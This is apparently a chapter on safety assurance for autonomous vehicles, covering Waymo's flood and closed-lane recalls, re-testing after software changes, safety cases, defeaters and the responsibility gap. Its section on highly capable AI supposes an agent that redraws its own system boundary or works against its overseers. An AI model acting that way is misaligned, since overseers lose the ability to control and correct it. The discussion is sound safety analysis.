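A monitor on the vehicle works in fractions of a second, but other problems develop over minutes or months. One is leaving the operational design domain. The illustrative shuttle is allowed to run in rain of up to 4 mm an hour. If its monitor reacts only when the rain passes that limit, the shuttle may already be minutes from a good stopping place. As with the van, it isn't enough to be within the limit now. If the journey takes ten minutes and rain in the area can intensify from 2 to 4 mm an hour in that time, the operator should stop sending out shuttles when the rain reaches 2 mm an hour.

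An operator can narrow a system's operating limits quickly, but this works only as well as the forecasts and maps used to set those limits. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but wrongly carried on. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to exclude conditions with a higher risk of floods on fast roads. It also recalled 3,791 vehicles while it developed a permanent fix. About two weeks after the recall, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

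Slow changes are easier to miss because no single day looks different. A hedge grows across a sight line, a school opens, or electric scooters become popular. The best way to catch them is to check the assumptions behind the requirements against measurements. For example, the shuttle's speed limit at the hospital frontage is based on the assumption that adults step out at no more than 1.5 metres a second. The shuttle's sensors can record how fast people step out, and if faster speeds become common, the team can revisit the limit without waiting for a collision.

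Such measurements are leading indicators, which show that risk is changing before it produces harm. Other examples are hard braking, calls for remote help, disagreements between sensors, and interventions by the monitor. They are useful because they are frequent. If the monitor normally intervenes 40 times a week across the fleet, chance alone would produce 60 or more interventions in only about one week in 500. A week with that many is therefore worth investigating at once, whereas comparing deaths would take over a century.

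Interpreting intervention counts is harder. A rise might mean that the controller has got worse, the street has changed, or the monitor has become oversensitive, while a fall might mean that the monitor is missing errors that it used to detect. A team under pressure to lower the count can also raise the monitor's threshold, so the team should track several indicators and record every change to how it measures them.

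### Waymo on the freeway

Operators usually widen a system's limits in steps, so that each new risk affects few people while the operators learn about it. Waymo opened driverless freeway rides in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that passengers who had signed up for new features would get the rides first. This limited the number of trips but not the kinds of situation the cars could meet, because the rides ran 24 hours a day. Road crews often close lanes at night, so starting with daytime rides might have kept the cars away from many closures during the first stage.

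Regulators can also control some of the steps. A letter from California's utilities commission, CPUC (2026), shows that Waymo had to seek approval of an updated passenger safety plan to carry passengers in more of the state and in a new vehicle called the Ojai. But no plan will list every situation the cars will meet. By August 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described its cars as still meeting situations they had no scripted response for.

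Closed freeway lanes were one of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and later news reports give the sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles known closures |
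| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Its safety board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software; freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least eight more cars enter closed lanes; Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
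| Days later | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall for closed lanes |

The October and November events come from a recall notice described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). By then, California had barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company had suspended freeway driving nationwide (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The new recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A second recall, filed with it, was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

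Parts of Waymo's response show continual assurance working as it should. Waymo treated each entry into a closed lane as a warning rather than waiting for a serious crash, and it narrowed the operating limits within a day of the Bay Area events. But it did badly at judging when to widen them again. It introduced a remedy three times, and each time more cars drove into closed lanes afterwards.

The first remedy, better information about planned closures, was an obvious answer in Phoenix, where the cars had missed signs for them. In the Bay Area, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and a list of planned closures does not correct those priorities. A fix tested mainly against the events that prompted it will tend to pass, because its developers wrote it with those events in mind. A separate team needs to look for other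 ways the same hazard could arise, such as cones without signs, signs without cones, or a lorry hiding both.

The June software also slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone, which seems wise. Slowing for a false alarm on an open freeway creates a new hazard for the traffic behind, though, so the evidence for a fix like this should include how often the car slows needlessly. Showing that the car enters a closed lane in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 encounters without an entry. Waymo could get most of these from simulation and closed courses, but only if the simulated and staged closures resemble those on real freeways.

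The pattern also occurs off freeways. On 17 November 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses that had their stop arms out, and said it now expected them to do better than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, then counted five more incidents that month.

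### What to redo after a change

After each update, the team has to repeat the tests for anything the change could affect. Otherwise, it would be relying on evidence about software that no longer runs. Repeating every test would slow updates so much that vehicles with known faults would stay on the road. The following example shows how this might work for the shuttle.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to redo |
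|---|---|---|
| Retrained pedestrian detector | Brake tests; calculation of the stopping distance | Detection rates for each group of pedestrians; the monitor's miss rate; whole-vehicle tests |
| New type of tyre | Tests of the detector alone | Stopping distances in wet and dry; the distance at which the monitor acts |
| Less sensitive monitor | Tests of the detector and brakes | Missed errors and needless stops; proof that the shuttle can still stop in time |
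| Permission to run in heavier rain | Checks of the logic that do not depend on weather | Detection, braking, the monitor's sensors, and the list of safe stopping places |

Replacing the main controller can raise the monitor's miss rate, shown in the first row, even if the monitor is unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues are right that a proof about the monitor still holds when the main controller is replaced, because the proof covers any command the controller might give. But the proof assumes that the monitor has an accurate picture of the road. If the new detector fails mainly in low sun, and low sun also affects the monitor, the monitor could miss 5 per cent of errors instead of 1 per cent. Unsafe events would then occur about once in 20,000 hours instead of once in 100,000.

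In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for tracking such dependencies throughout a system's life. At design time, engineers annotate each safety claim with the assumptions behind it, the monitor that will check them and the effort needed to produce the evidence again.

While the system operates, one kind of monitor checks the assumptions and another tracks a confidence score for each claim. If an assumption fails, or the score drops below a set level such as 0.95, the claim is reopened for review. After an update or repeated alarms, the team sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. It then redoes the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, ordering the work by cost and importance to safety.

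The claim that the shuttle can stop for an adult who steps out would carry the note "assumes 1.5 metres a second or less". A series of faster pedestrians would automatically reopen the claim. This would improve on a document that is read only at audits. The confidence score is less convincing. Abeywickrama and colleagues list several mathematical methods for calculating one but have not yet chosen or tested any, and readers could easily mistake a score of 0.95 for a 95 per cent chance that the claim is true.

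The researchers have built only the design-time part and tried it on a model of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in a fixed order, measures radiation and sends back the readings. A "safety wrapper" between its navigation software and its motors works much like a Simplex monitor and has three modes.

| Mode | Trigger | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Radiation below the first threshold | Follows its route at full speed |
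| Caution | Above the first threshold | Continues slowly and ignores the operator's commands |
| Emergency retrieval | Above the second threshold | Halts where it is, ignores the operator's commands and waits for someone to recover it |

Because the wrapper follows written rules, its model is tiny compared with a neural network. In the checks for which Abeywickrama and colleagues give figures, the model had 209 states, so software could examine every one and prove that the wrapper never gets stuck and always reacts the same way to the same events. They also wrote requirements that each radiation level should produce the right speed, and used a second tool to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden area. When an engineer changes a property that the second tool checks, a plug-in reruns the analysis and rewrites the matching part of the safety argument.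 Engineers still have to add the notes for later stages by hand.

The wrapper's last mode stops the robot where radiation has just passed the higher threshold and blocks the operator from driving it out. The wrapper's proofs can't establish whether this is the best response. Blocking commands protects against a rash operator, but Auto GCAS lets the pilot interrupt it. If the robot's electronics fail where it stopped, a person may have to go in to fetch it, which the robot was meant to prevent. Backing away along the route it has just measured might be a better minimal-risk condition, at least while the battery lasts.

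## Building and challenging the safety case

By this stage the shuttle's team has brake tests, detection rates, a proof about the monitor and many simulation results. None of these shows that the shuttle is acceptably safe, and more evidence would not help an outsider who cannot see how the pieces fit together or what is missing. A safety case joins the evidence into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured and defensible. Defensibility is the more important quality, because an assessor can only use a case that is clear enough to challenge.

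### The parts of a case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as test results or a proof. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A case also needs context, which fixes what the claim is about, and assumptions, which the argument relies on without proving. Here is how the parts might look for one claim about the hospital frontage. (All the shuttle's figures are illustrative.)

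| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The front of the shuttle will not hit an adult who steps out from between the parked cars |
| Context | The mapped frontage, in rain of up to 4 mm an hour |
| Assumption | Adults step out at no more than 1.5 metres a second |
| Argument | At 14 km/h, with a 1.5-metre gap, half a second to react and braking of 4 m/s², the shuttle either stops in time or has already passed |
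| Evidence | Trials with dummies, brake tests on a wet road, detection rates, and logs of the shuttle's speed and distance from parked cars |

The argument is the part of a safety case that teams most often leave out. They write down a claim and attach a test report without explaining why the report supports the claim. In this example, the dummy trials support the claim only if the detector responds to dummies much as it does to people, and the team has to explain why it would.

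### A short case for the shuttle

Six claims support the top claim, which the team started from: within its operational design domain, the shuttle can run without an attendant and kill fewer people per kilometre than the minibuses it replaces.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The team has found the hazards that matter | Hazard analyses, reports of other operators' accidents, trial drives | Nobody can count the hazards that remain |
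| 2. The requirements keep the risk from each hazard tolerable | Calculations such as the speed limit at the frontage | Assumptions about how people behave |
| 3. The shuttle meets the requirements | Tests, proofs about the planner, detection rates for each group of pedestrians | The detector |
| 4. Nothing else aboard interferes | Separate computers for the passengers' screens and the driving software | Shared power supplies |
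| 5. The shuttle reaches a safe stop when it cannot continue | Fault trials, the map of stopping places | Faults that stop many shuttles at once |
| 6. The team will notice if any of this ceases to be true | Monitoring of the assumptions, rules for repeating tests after an update | Slow changes in the street |

Claim 4, which Bloomfield and Rushby call innocuity, is easy to forget. They apply it to any part of the system that does not come from the requirements, such as the unused functions in a software library.

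Writing the case down exposes a problem with claim 2. No practical speed limit protects a child who runs out from between the parked cars. The team has to record this remaining risk and argue that it is tolerable, perhaps by estimating how often children run out there and how a minibus would fare. The team also has to record the risk to the 200 people who cross every day, which rises by a quarter. Test reports alone would not cover either risk.

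### UL 4600, SACE and Waymo's method

UL 4600, which covers products that operate without human supervision, is the best-known standard for an autonomous vehicle's safety case. UL explains that it prescribes the topics a case must address, including how faults are handled without a human operator, but does not set a required level of safety. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* adds that it gives criteria for assessing a case without dictating what the case should look like. The standard's scope statement, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Two shuttles with very different risks could therefore both conform. The standard is most useful for catching omissions, because a team has to respond to long lists of prompts that other people wrote. The third edition, from March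 2023, extended it to lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

The University of York's guidance, known as SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), sets out a process for the whole vehicle, whereas AMLAS deals only with its learned components. It has eight stages:

1. Describe the operating context.
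2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Define a safe operating concept.
4. Derive safety requirements.
5. Assure the design.
6. Manage hazardous failures.
7. Deal with operation outside the intended context.
8. Verify the result.

Each stage produces part of the argument, following a pattern that York supplies. In the third and most distinctive stage, the shuttle's team would have to decide how the vehicle should behave near parked cars before writing any requirement for a component, and an assessor could dispute that decision separately. York has since published a broader framework, the BIG argument, which Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes as covering AI's place in society as well as its engineering.

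Waymo's method starts from the tests the company already runs. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) give each testing method a two-part claim: that the criterion for passing is reasonable, and that there is credible evidence that the cars meet it. For example, Waymo simulates conflicts and compares its software's performance in them with that of a modelled human driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. An assessor could challenge the choice of driver model separately from the software's score. Waymo writes the argument in ordinary language as a table, with columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments.

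*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before approving a release. They include predicted collision rates, cybersecurity, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often cars stop where they shouldn't. Waymo uses expert judgement to weigh the results together because it thinks the risks cannot yet be combined into a single total. In its safety case, Waymo argues that a release which passes this review will be safe enough, so the case is largely about Waymo's process.

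| | UL 4600 | SACE | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | Topics to cover and criteria for assessing a case | Stages to follow and patterns for the argument | A way to justify each test the company uses |
| Target for acceptable risk | The developer chooses | The developer chooses | Set internally; the two papers give no figures |
| What can still go wrong | A complete case for a dangerous vehicle | A faithful process with weak evidence | An outsider can examine the method but not the results |

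The shuttle's team could use all three together by building its case in SACE's stages, checking it for gaps against UL 4600 and borrowing Waymo's columns. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed practice for deciding when a vehicle is ready, so the team would not be departing from one.

### Looking for reasons to doubt it

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a piece of evidence. Suppose the shuttle's team claims that its detector reports every pedestrian within 0.2 seconds of their becoming visible. A recording in which the detector misses someone crouching to tie a shoelace rebuts the claim. An audit that finds wrong labels in the test set undermines the evidence. If the test set is accurate but all its images date from summer, the evidence is sound but gives little support to a claim that also covers January. Specialists call this an undercutting defeater,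 and reviewers easily miss it because each document they check is correct.

The team can answer a defeater with better evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt unresolved and say how much it matters. It can also challenge the defeater itself. For example, the miss may have been harmless if the person tying the shoelace was on the far pavement. The team should not file the defeater away without responding to it. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot's slow response to MCAS was strong evidence against the company's assumption about reaction times, but Boeing kept the assumption.

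The people who built a system are poorly placed to find defeaters in its safety case, partly because they have already fixed every problem they could think of. Independent review therefore matters, but the degree of independence varies widely. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, UL 4600's independent assessor may be an employee of the company being assessed. An employee may know where to look much better than an outsider would, but also has more to lose by finding a problem.

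An outside reviewer may examine only part of the problem. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme by reading policy documents and interviewing staff. TÜV SÜD confirmed that the programme met an industry best practice and ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance cases. That same month, Waymo changed its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with their stop arms out. This doesn't contradict the audit, which examined how Waymo manages its safety arguments, because a well-managed argument can still contain a false claim.

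Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 makes challenging a safety case part of building it. Developers record defeaters, or reasons for doubt, alongside claims and show how they resolved each one. The reasoning at each step should rest on an established theory of why that kind of evidence supports that kind of claim. Ideally the finished case is "indefeasible", meaning that developers have looked so thoroughly that no new information could change the verdict. No case for a vehicle on an open street will meet that standard, so in practice developers list the remaining doubts and judge whether they are small enough.

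The method also weighs evidence by how well it separates the claim from its opposite:

weight = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a design review would find nothing wrong with 90 per cent of sound designs and 60 per cent of seriously flawed ones. A clean review then has a weight of 1.5 (90 divided by 60), which would raise a person's confidence from 50 per cent to only 60. Now suppose a road test is long enough that a barely unacceptable system would get through it without failing one time in 20, while the alternative is a system that almost never fails. A clean test then has a weight of about 20 and would raise the same person's confidence from 50 per cent to about 95.

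Small doubts also add up. The shuttle's top claim depends on all six supporting claims being true. If the team is 95 per cent sure of each, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 74 per cent sure of all six. Depending on how the doubts are related, that figure could be as low as 70 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the top claim even in that worst case, the team would need to be more than 99 per cent sure of each supporting claim.

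Justifying such numbers is harder than multiplying them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model could not seriously help with cyberattacks. It reports that quantifying confidence was difficult, but that trying to do so improved the case. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which requires a case to be logically sound before anyone assigns it a probability. Earlier templates from the consultancy Adelard, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), included generic defeaters and ways to express confidence in evidence, as well as arguments for learned sensors and safety monitors.

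### How a 99.5 per cent pass rate can miss a 98 per cent target

An example shows how much a defeater can change. Suppose a component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5 per cent, and its target is 98 per cent. If we consider only chance variation in the tests, the lower 95 per cent confidence bound is about 99.4 per cent, which seems comfortably above the target.

Reviewers then examine the test data. Some labels may be wrong, and the tests may not represent the conditions of use. Correcting for both might lower the estimate to 98.76 per cent, which is still above the target. But the corrections are uncertain, and including that uncertainty could push the lower bound below 98 per cent. The same tests would then no longer support the claim.

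A similar calculation for the shuttle shows one possible source of such an uncertainty. Its detector also passes 99.5 per cent of tests overall, with a pass rate of 99.7 per cent in daylight and 97.7 per cent after dark. Only a tenth of the tests take place after dark, compared with three-tenths of the service, so the expected pass rate in service is 99.1 per cent.

The team next rechecks the labels on 500 of the recorded passes. In two of them, a person was standing in the shadows, but the scene had been labelled empty and the detector had found no one. If 0.4 per cent of all passes are really misses, the estimate falls to 98.7 per cent. Two errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, though, and at 95 per cent confidence the true share could be as high as 6.3/500, or 1.26 per cent. That puts the lower bound at about 97.9 per cent, just under the target.

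Running another 40,000 tests with the same labelling process would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from the 500 rechecks. If the team rechecked 5,000 passes and found errors at the same rate, the bound would rise to about 98.5 per cent and the claim would hold. So the exercise tells the team what to do next as well as whether it has passed. (It should recheck the recorded failures too, since a few will turn out to be correct answers with wrong labels.)

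### How much to trust the learned part

The detector is the weakest point in the shuttle's safety case, and specialists disagree about how to handle it. Bloomfield and Rushby take what they call the dependability perspective. They trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that catch its errors. In their terms, a pure version of this view gives the learned component no "assurance credit". Engineers have long treated bought-in software in much the same way when they could not inspect how it was written.

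The opposite view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is that engineers must assure the learned part itself through careful training, restrictions and testing. York's AMLAS is largely an attempt to do this well. Bloomfield and Rushby object that people who take this approach often fail to assess realistically how bad the harms could be and how much confidence is needed as a result. But they accept its strongest argument, that a guard for a system operating on public streets usually needs machine learning too. They see the two views as ends of a spectrum.

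The monitor's arithmetic shows where on the spectrum a particular system has to be. Let R be the tolerable rate of unsafe events, m the share of ordinary errors that the guard misses, and β the share of errors whose cause also blinds the guard. The learned controller may then make dangerous errors at a rate of at most

R / (β + (1 − β)m)

The following results are based on the shuttle's target of one unsafe event in 10 million hours and a guard that misses one ordinary error in 10,000.

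| Share of errors that also blind the guard (β) | The controller may err dangerously once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 11,000 hours |
| 1% | 101,000 hours |
| 10% | 1 million hours |
| 100% | 10 million hours |

Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with a failure rate of roughly one in 1,000, modest assurance with one in a million and strong assurance with one in a billion. Weak assurance of the controller is enough if the guard perceives its surroundings in a completely different way from the controller. If the two share a tenth of their blind spots, the controller needs modest assurance, which is already hard to achieve for a neural network.

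How much the team relies on the guard rather than the learned component can differ between hazards in the same vehicle. A laser scanner and a written rule can stop the shuttle short of a parked van without recognising what it is, so the team can rely on this guard for that hazard. The guard can't recognise that a police officer is waving the shuttle back, so there the team has to rely mostly on the learned component. A person about to step off the kerb falls in between, because a laser can detect that something is there but not what it will do next.

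Where a guard must use learned perception, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to limit the trust it needs. One is to divide the operational design domain into small pieces ("micro-ODDs"). A detector is much easier to assure for "the frontage in daylight, dry" than for the whole route in any permitted weather. The shuttle must then reliably identify which piece it is in, though a clock and a rain gauge can provide much of that information.

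### Whether safety cases make systems safer

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005. In a 2009 inquiry report, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger posed by fuel pipes close to a very hot air duct. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified when it handed over its work. An independent adviser had taken part throughout. Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

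A bad safety case does more damage than none, because it leads the next person to believe that somebody has already checked for hazards. Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review nevertheless recommended keeping the method, with shorter cases that concentrate on an aircraft's main risks and are written by people who know the aircraft.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, makes the more basic objection that people told to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. A tidy tree of claims may then make their argument look more convincing than it deserves. She thinks engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. Favarò and colleagues concede that this criticism may apply to Waymo's format, and they added the columns for limitations and counter-arguments in response. The columns are an improvement, but the one for counter-arguments records alternatives that Waymo considered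 and why it rejected them, so it has no obvious place for a counter-argument that turned out to be right. Giving a separate team the job of defeating the case, and crediting that team for what it finds, seems a stronger remedy.

There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. But it also gave the industry a new safety regulator and changed much else, so we can't tell from a better record afterwards how much the safety cases contributed. A controlled trial is unlikely, since few regulators would exempt half an industry. Defenders can argue that Boeing's assumption about pilots' reaction times, or Uber's about where people cross, would have been harder to miss if somebody had had to sign a table that listed it. That is plausible, but people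 believed roughly the same about the Nimrod's safety case. For the shuttle, writing a case costs little compared with producing the evidence for it, so even a small improvement in safety would probably justify the expense. There is too little evidence, though, to treat a completed case as a safeguard in itself.

### The objection from highly capable AI

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, November 2026) argues that it is unclear how to apply these methods to highly capable AI, or whether they work there. Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, is not hostile to these methods, but argues that anyone who tries to apply them to such AI immediately meets unsolved scientific problems, the same ones studied in agent foundations, the theoretical research into what an agent is and how it pursues goals.

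The first step in a safety case is to draw a boundary around the system. Long explains that a boundary drawn too tightly leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, while one drawn too widely includes risks the designer cannot control. For the shuttle, the choice takes some thought but is manageable. The remote supervisors and the map belong inside, and the council's parking bays belong outside. The same step would be harder for an AI agent that can write and run its own programs or persuade people to act for it, because the agent could move the boundary after its designers had drawn it. Long also notes that safety arguments usually concern intended use and leave out adversaries. Those two concerns could no longer be separated if the system itself worked against its overseers.

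Lee and colleagues describe more immediate difficulties with current AI models. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There may be no agreed right answer to test it against, and its supplier may update it without the knowledge of the organisation that wrote the safety case. Lee and colleagues nevertheless want to keep using safety cases, with templates designed for comparison against a baseline and for frequent revision. This would help with the supplier's updates, but it would not establish where the boundary of a highly capable agent lies.

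A better reply is that an argument nobody can complete is still informative. If a developer cannot define the system, list its hazards or say what evidence would count, the safety case remains unfinished, which is a reason not to deploy. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that existential risks might require a failure rate of about one in a trillion, and they do not accept recovery after a failure as an answer where the harm would be irreversible. No current method comes near that figure. Long's objection is much weaker for the shuttle, which cannot rewrite its software or choose a new purpose, but it would become stronger if the team let a general-purpose AI model control the driving.

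### Signs of a weak case

A reader does not need to be a specialist to notice most of these.

- The top claim is "the system is safe", with no mention of the use, the conditions or the comparison.
- The wording gets stronger on the way up. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* uses the example of 10,000 tests in which an AI agent never leaks confidential data. "We saw no leak in 10,000 tests" is true. "It cannot leak" is a different claim, and those tests would barely support a rate below one in 3,300.
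- The team chose its target or baseline after it had seen the results.
- The case contains no defeaters, or its authors wrote all of them and rejected every one.
- Many hazards are still open or unclassified, and the summary does not give the number.
- Years without an accident take the place of an analysis.
- The argument multiplies the failure rates of a system and its backup, but nobody has listed what the two have in common.
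- A certificate or an audit of the company's procedures appears where there should be evidence about the vehicle.
- The evidence comes from an earlier version of the software, with no explanation of why it still applies.
- The confidence figures are precise, and nobody can say how the authors arrived at them.
- The people who run the service have never read the case, or could not say which of its assumptions they are supposed to be watching.

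## Who answers for the system's decisions

Suppose a child runs out from between the parked cars outside the hospital and the shuttle hits her. The safety case recorded this risk and argued that it was tolerable, so the accident does not prove the case wrong. Her parents will still want to know who decided that the shuttle could pass parked cars at 14 km/h, whether it was keeping to that speed, and what will now change. If a minibus had hit her, they could start by asking the driver, but no person was choosing the shuttle's speed at the time.

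Safety engineering makes such accidents rarer. Accountability means that a named party has a duty to answer for them, and had the authority to decide otherwise and the information to decide well. A remote supervisor who must answer for the shuttle's speed but cannot change it is a scapegoat. A manufacturer that controls the speed and holds all the data, but has no duty to explain itself, can stay silent. A licensing authority without the data can only repeat what the company told it.

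### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody can fairly hold this position comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argues that we hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who is responsible, because it specifies what the machine will do. A user who follows the manual controls the machine and accepts responsibility for the results, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns the house down, but its maker is responsible if it explodes.

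A machine that keeps learning in service upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. Such systems learn by trial and error, so errors are part of how they work. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which is unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

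*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict the choices of a system built to choose for itself. The commander who launched it did not pick the target. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to bear the responsibility themselves.

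Sparrow considers making somebody responsible in advance, but objects that this would punish commanders for things they could not control. The objection is good against punishing someone for an outcome, but much weaker against holding them to account for the decision to deploy. The lift's maker could not foresee that particular half hour, but could have measured how often the lift left people waiting and set a limit. The shuttle's team cannot predict which wheelchair users the detector will miss, but it knows that the detector missed 4 per cent of them in testing. Whoever approves the shuttle knowing that figure controls the risk, though not which users are missed. Matthias concedes something close to this in a footnote, which says that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

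Consent also removes some of the unfairness. A ship's captain answers for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep. The captain accepted that duty along with the authority to run the ship. The same arrangement is fair to a shuttle company's safety director only if the director could have refused to launch the service. Matthias's argument applies less well to the shuttle's detector than to the lift, because the detector does not learn between updates and the manufacturer chooses every change.

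A gap remains when everyone has done their job properly and the child is hurt anyway. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but her family can still receive compensation and an explanation. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of faultless accidents through insurance and taxes. This seems adequate for the shuttle but less so for Sparrow's aircraft, since the families of soldiers killed while surrendering could reasonably want more than a payment. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. His argument therefore depends partly on how often such a weapon would go wrong and what its commander knew about that, which testing could help establish.

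In practice, the more common injustice may be that the nearest person gets the blame. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, objects to using a "human-in-the-loop" to launder accountability. Cockburn's test is whether that person could "competently, reliably, and authoritatively change the outcome". An attendant with a stop button and only a second and a half to react would often fail this test.

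### What the accountable party needs

Assigning responsibility starts with decision rights, meaning who can change what. Cockburn wants suppliers, integrators and operators to draw up an explicit map of who is responsible for what, and to make sure it matches those rights. There would be a mismatch if, for example, a contract made the shuttle's operator responsible for its speed outside the hospital when only the manufacturer could edit the speed limits in its navigation map. Part of the shuttle's responsibility map might look like this.

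| Decision | Who takes it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Run the service in heavier rain | The operator's safety director, with the manufacturer's agreement | Test results for that rain |
| Install new software | The manufacturer's safety board | Fresh evidence for every claim the change affects |
| Move a shuttle after it has touched something | The remote supervisor | A clear view all round and underneath |
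| Stop the whole fleet | The supervisor on duty, the safety director or the regulator | Nobody's permission |

Setting out in writing who is accountable is not enough. Cockburn notes that safety standards in England's health service already divide accountability between the makers of digital products and the organisations that use them. Yet Cockburn also cites research showing that only 25.6 per cent of the digital technologies in use there were fully assured.

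The people who hold these rights then have to decide what the machine may never decide alone. In their US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) call such limits "negative requirements". These describe what a system must not do under any conditions, whereas ordinary requirements describe what it must do, such as reach the hospital stop. They would enforce negative requirements in a separate software component whose limits stay the same when developers update the rest, much as the shuttle's monitor can outlast several versions of its controller. Their framework is conceptual, and they did not test it on a vehicle.

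A prohibition works only if the system can tell when it applies. A shuttle that cannot detect a person underneath it will break even an absolute rule such as "Never drive with a person under the vehicle." The rule "After any unexpected contact, stay still until a supervisor has looked underneath" is easier to enforce because it needs only a sensor that registers the bump. However, this rule creates a different danger if the shuttle stays still in a junction.

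After an accident, investigators have to reconstruct what the system detected, what it planned and what it did. They also need the software and map versions, a record of any intervention by the monitor, and the video as the remote supervisor saw it. If that video was running two seconds late, the original camera recording would make the supervisor look careless.

No operator can keep all the sensor data. If the shuttle's sensors produced a gigabyte a second, they would produce about 43 terabytes in a 12-hour day. The shuttle could hold recent data temporarily and save the minute before and after any collision, which would take only 120 gigabytes, but it would save nothing if it failed to detect that it had hit someone. A continuous log of detections, plans and commands at a megabyte a second would take 43 gigabytes a day and would also cover undetected collisions. (All these figures are illustrative.)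 The operator should also give copies of the records to someone who has no reason to alter them.

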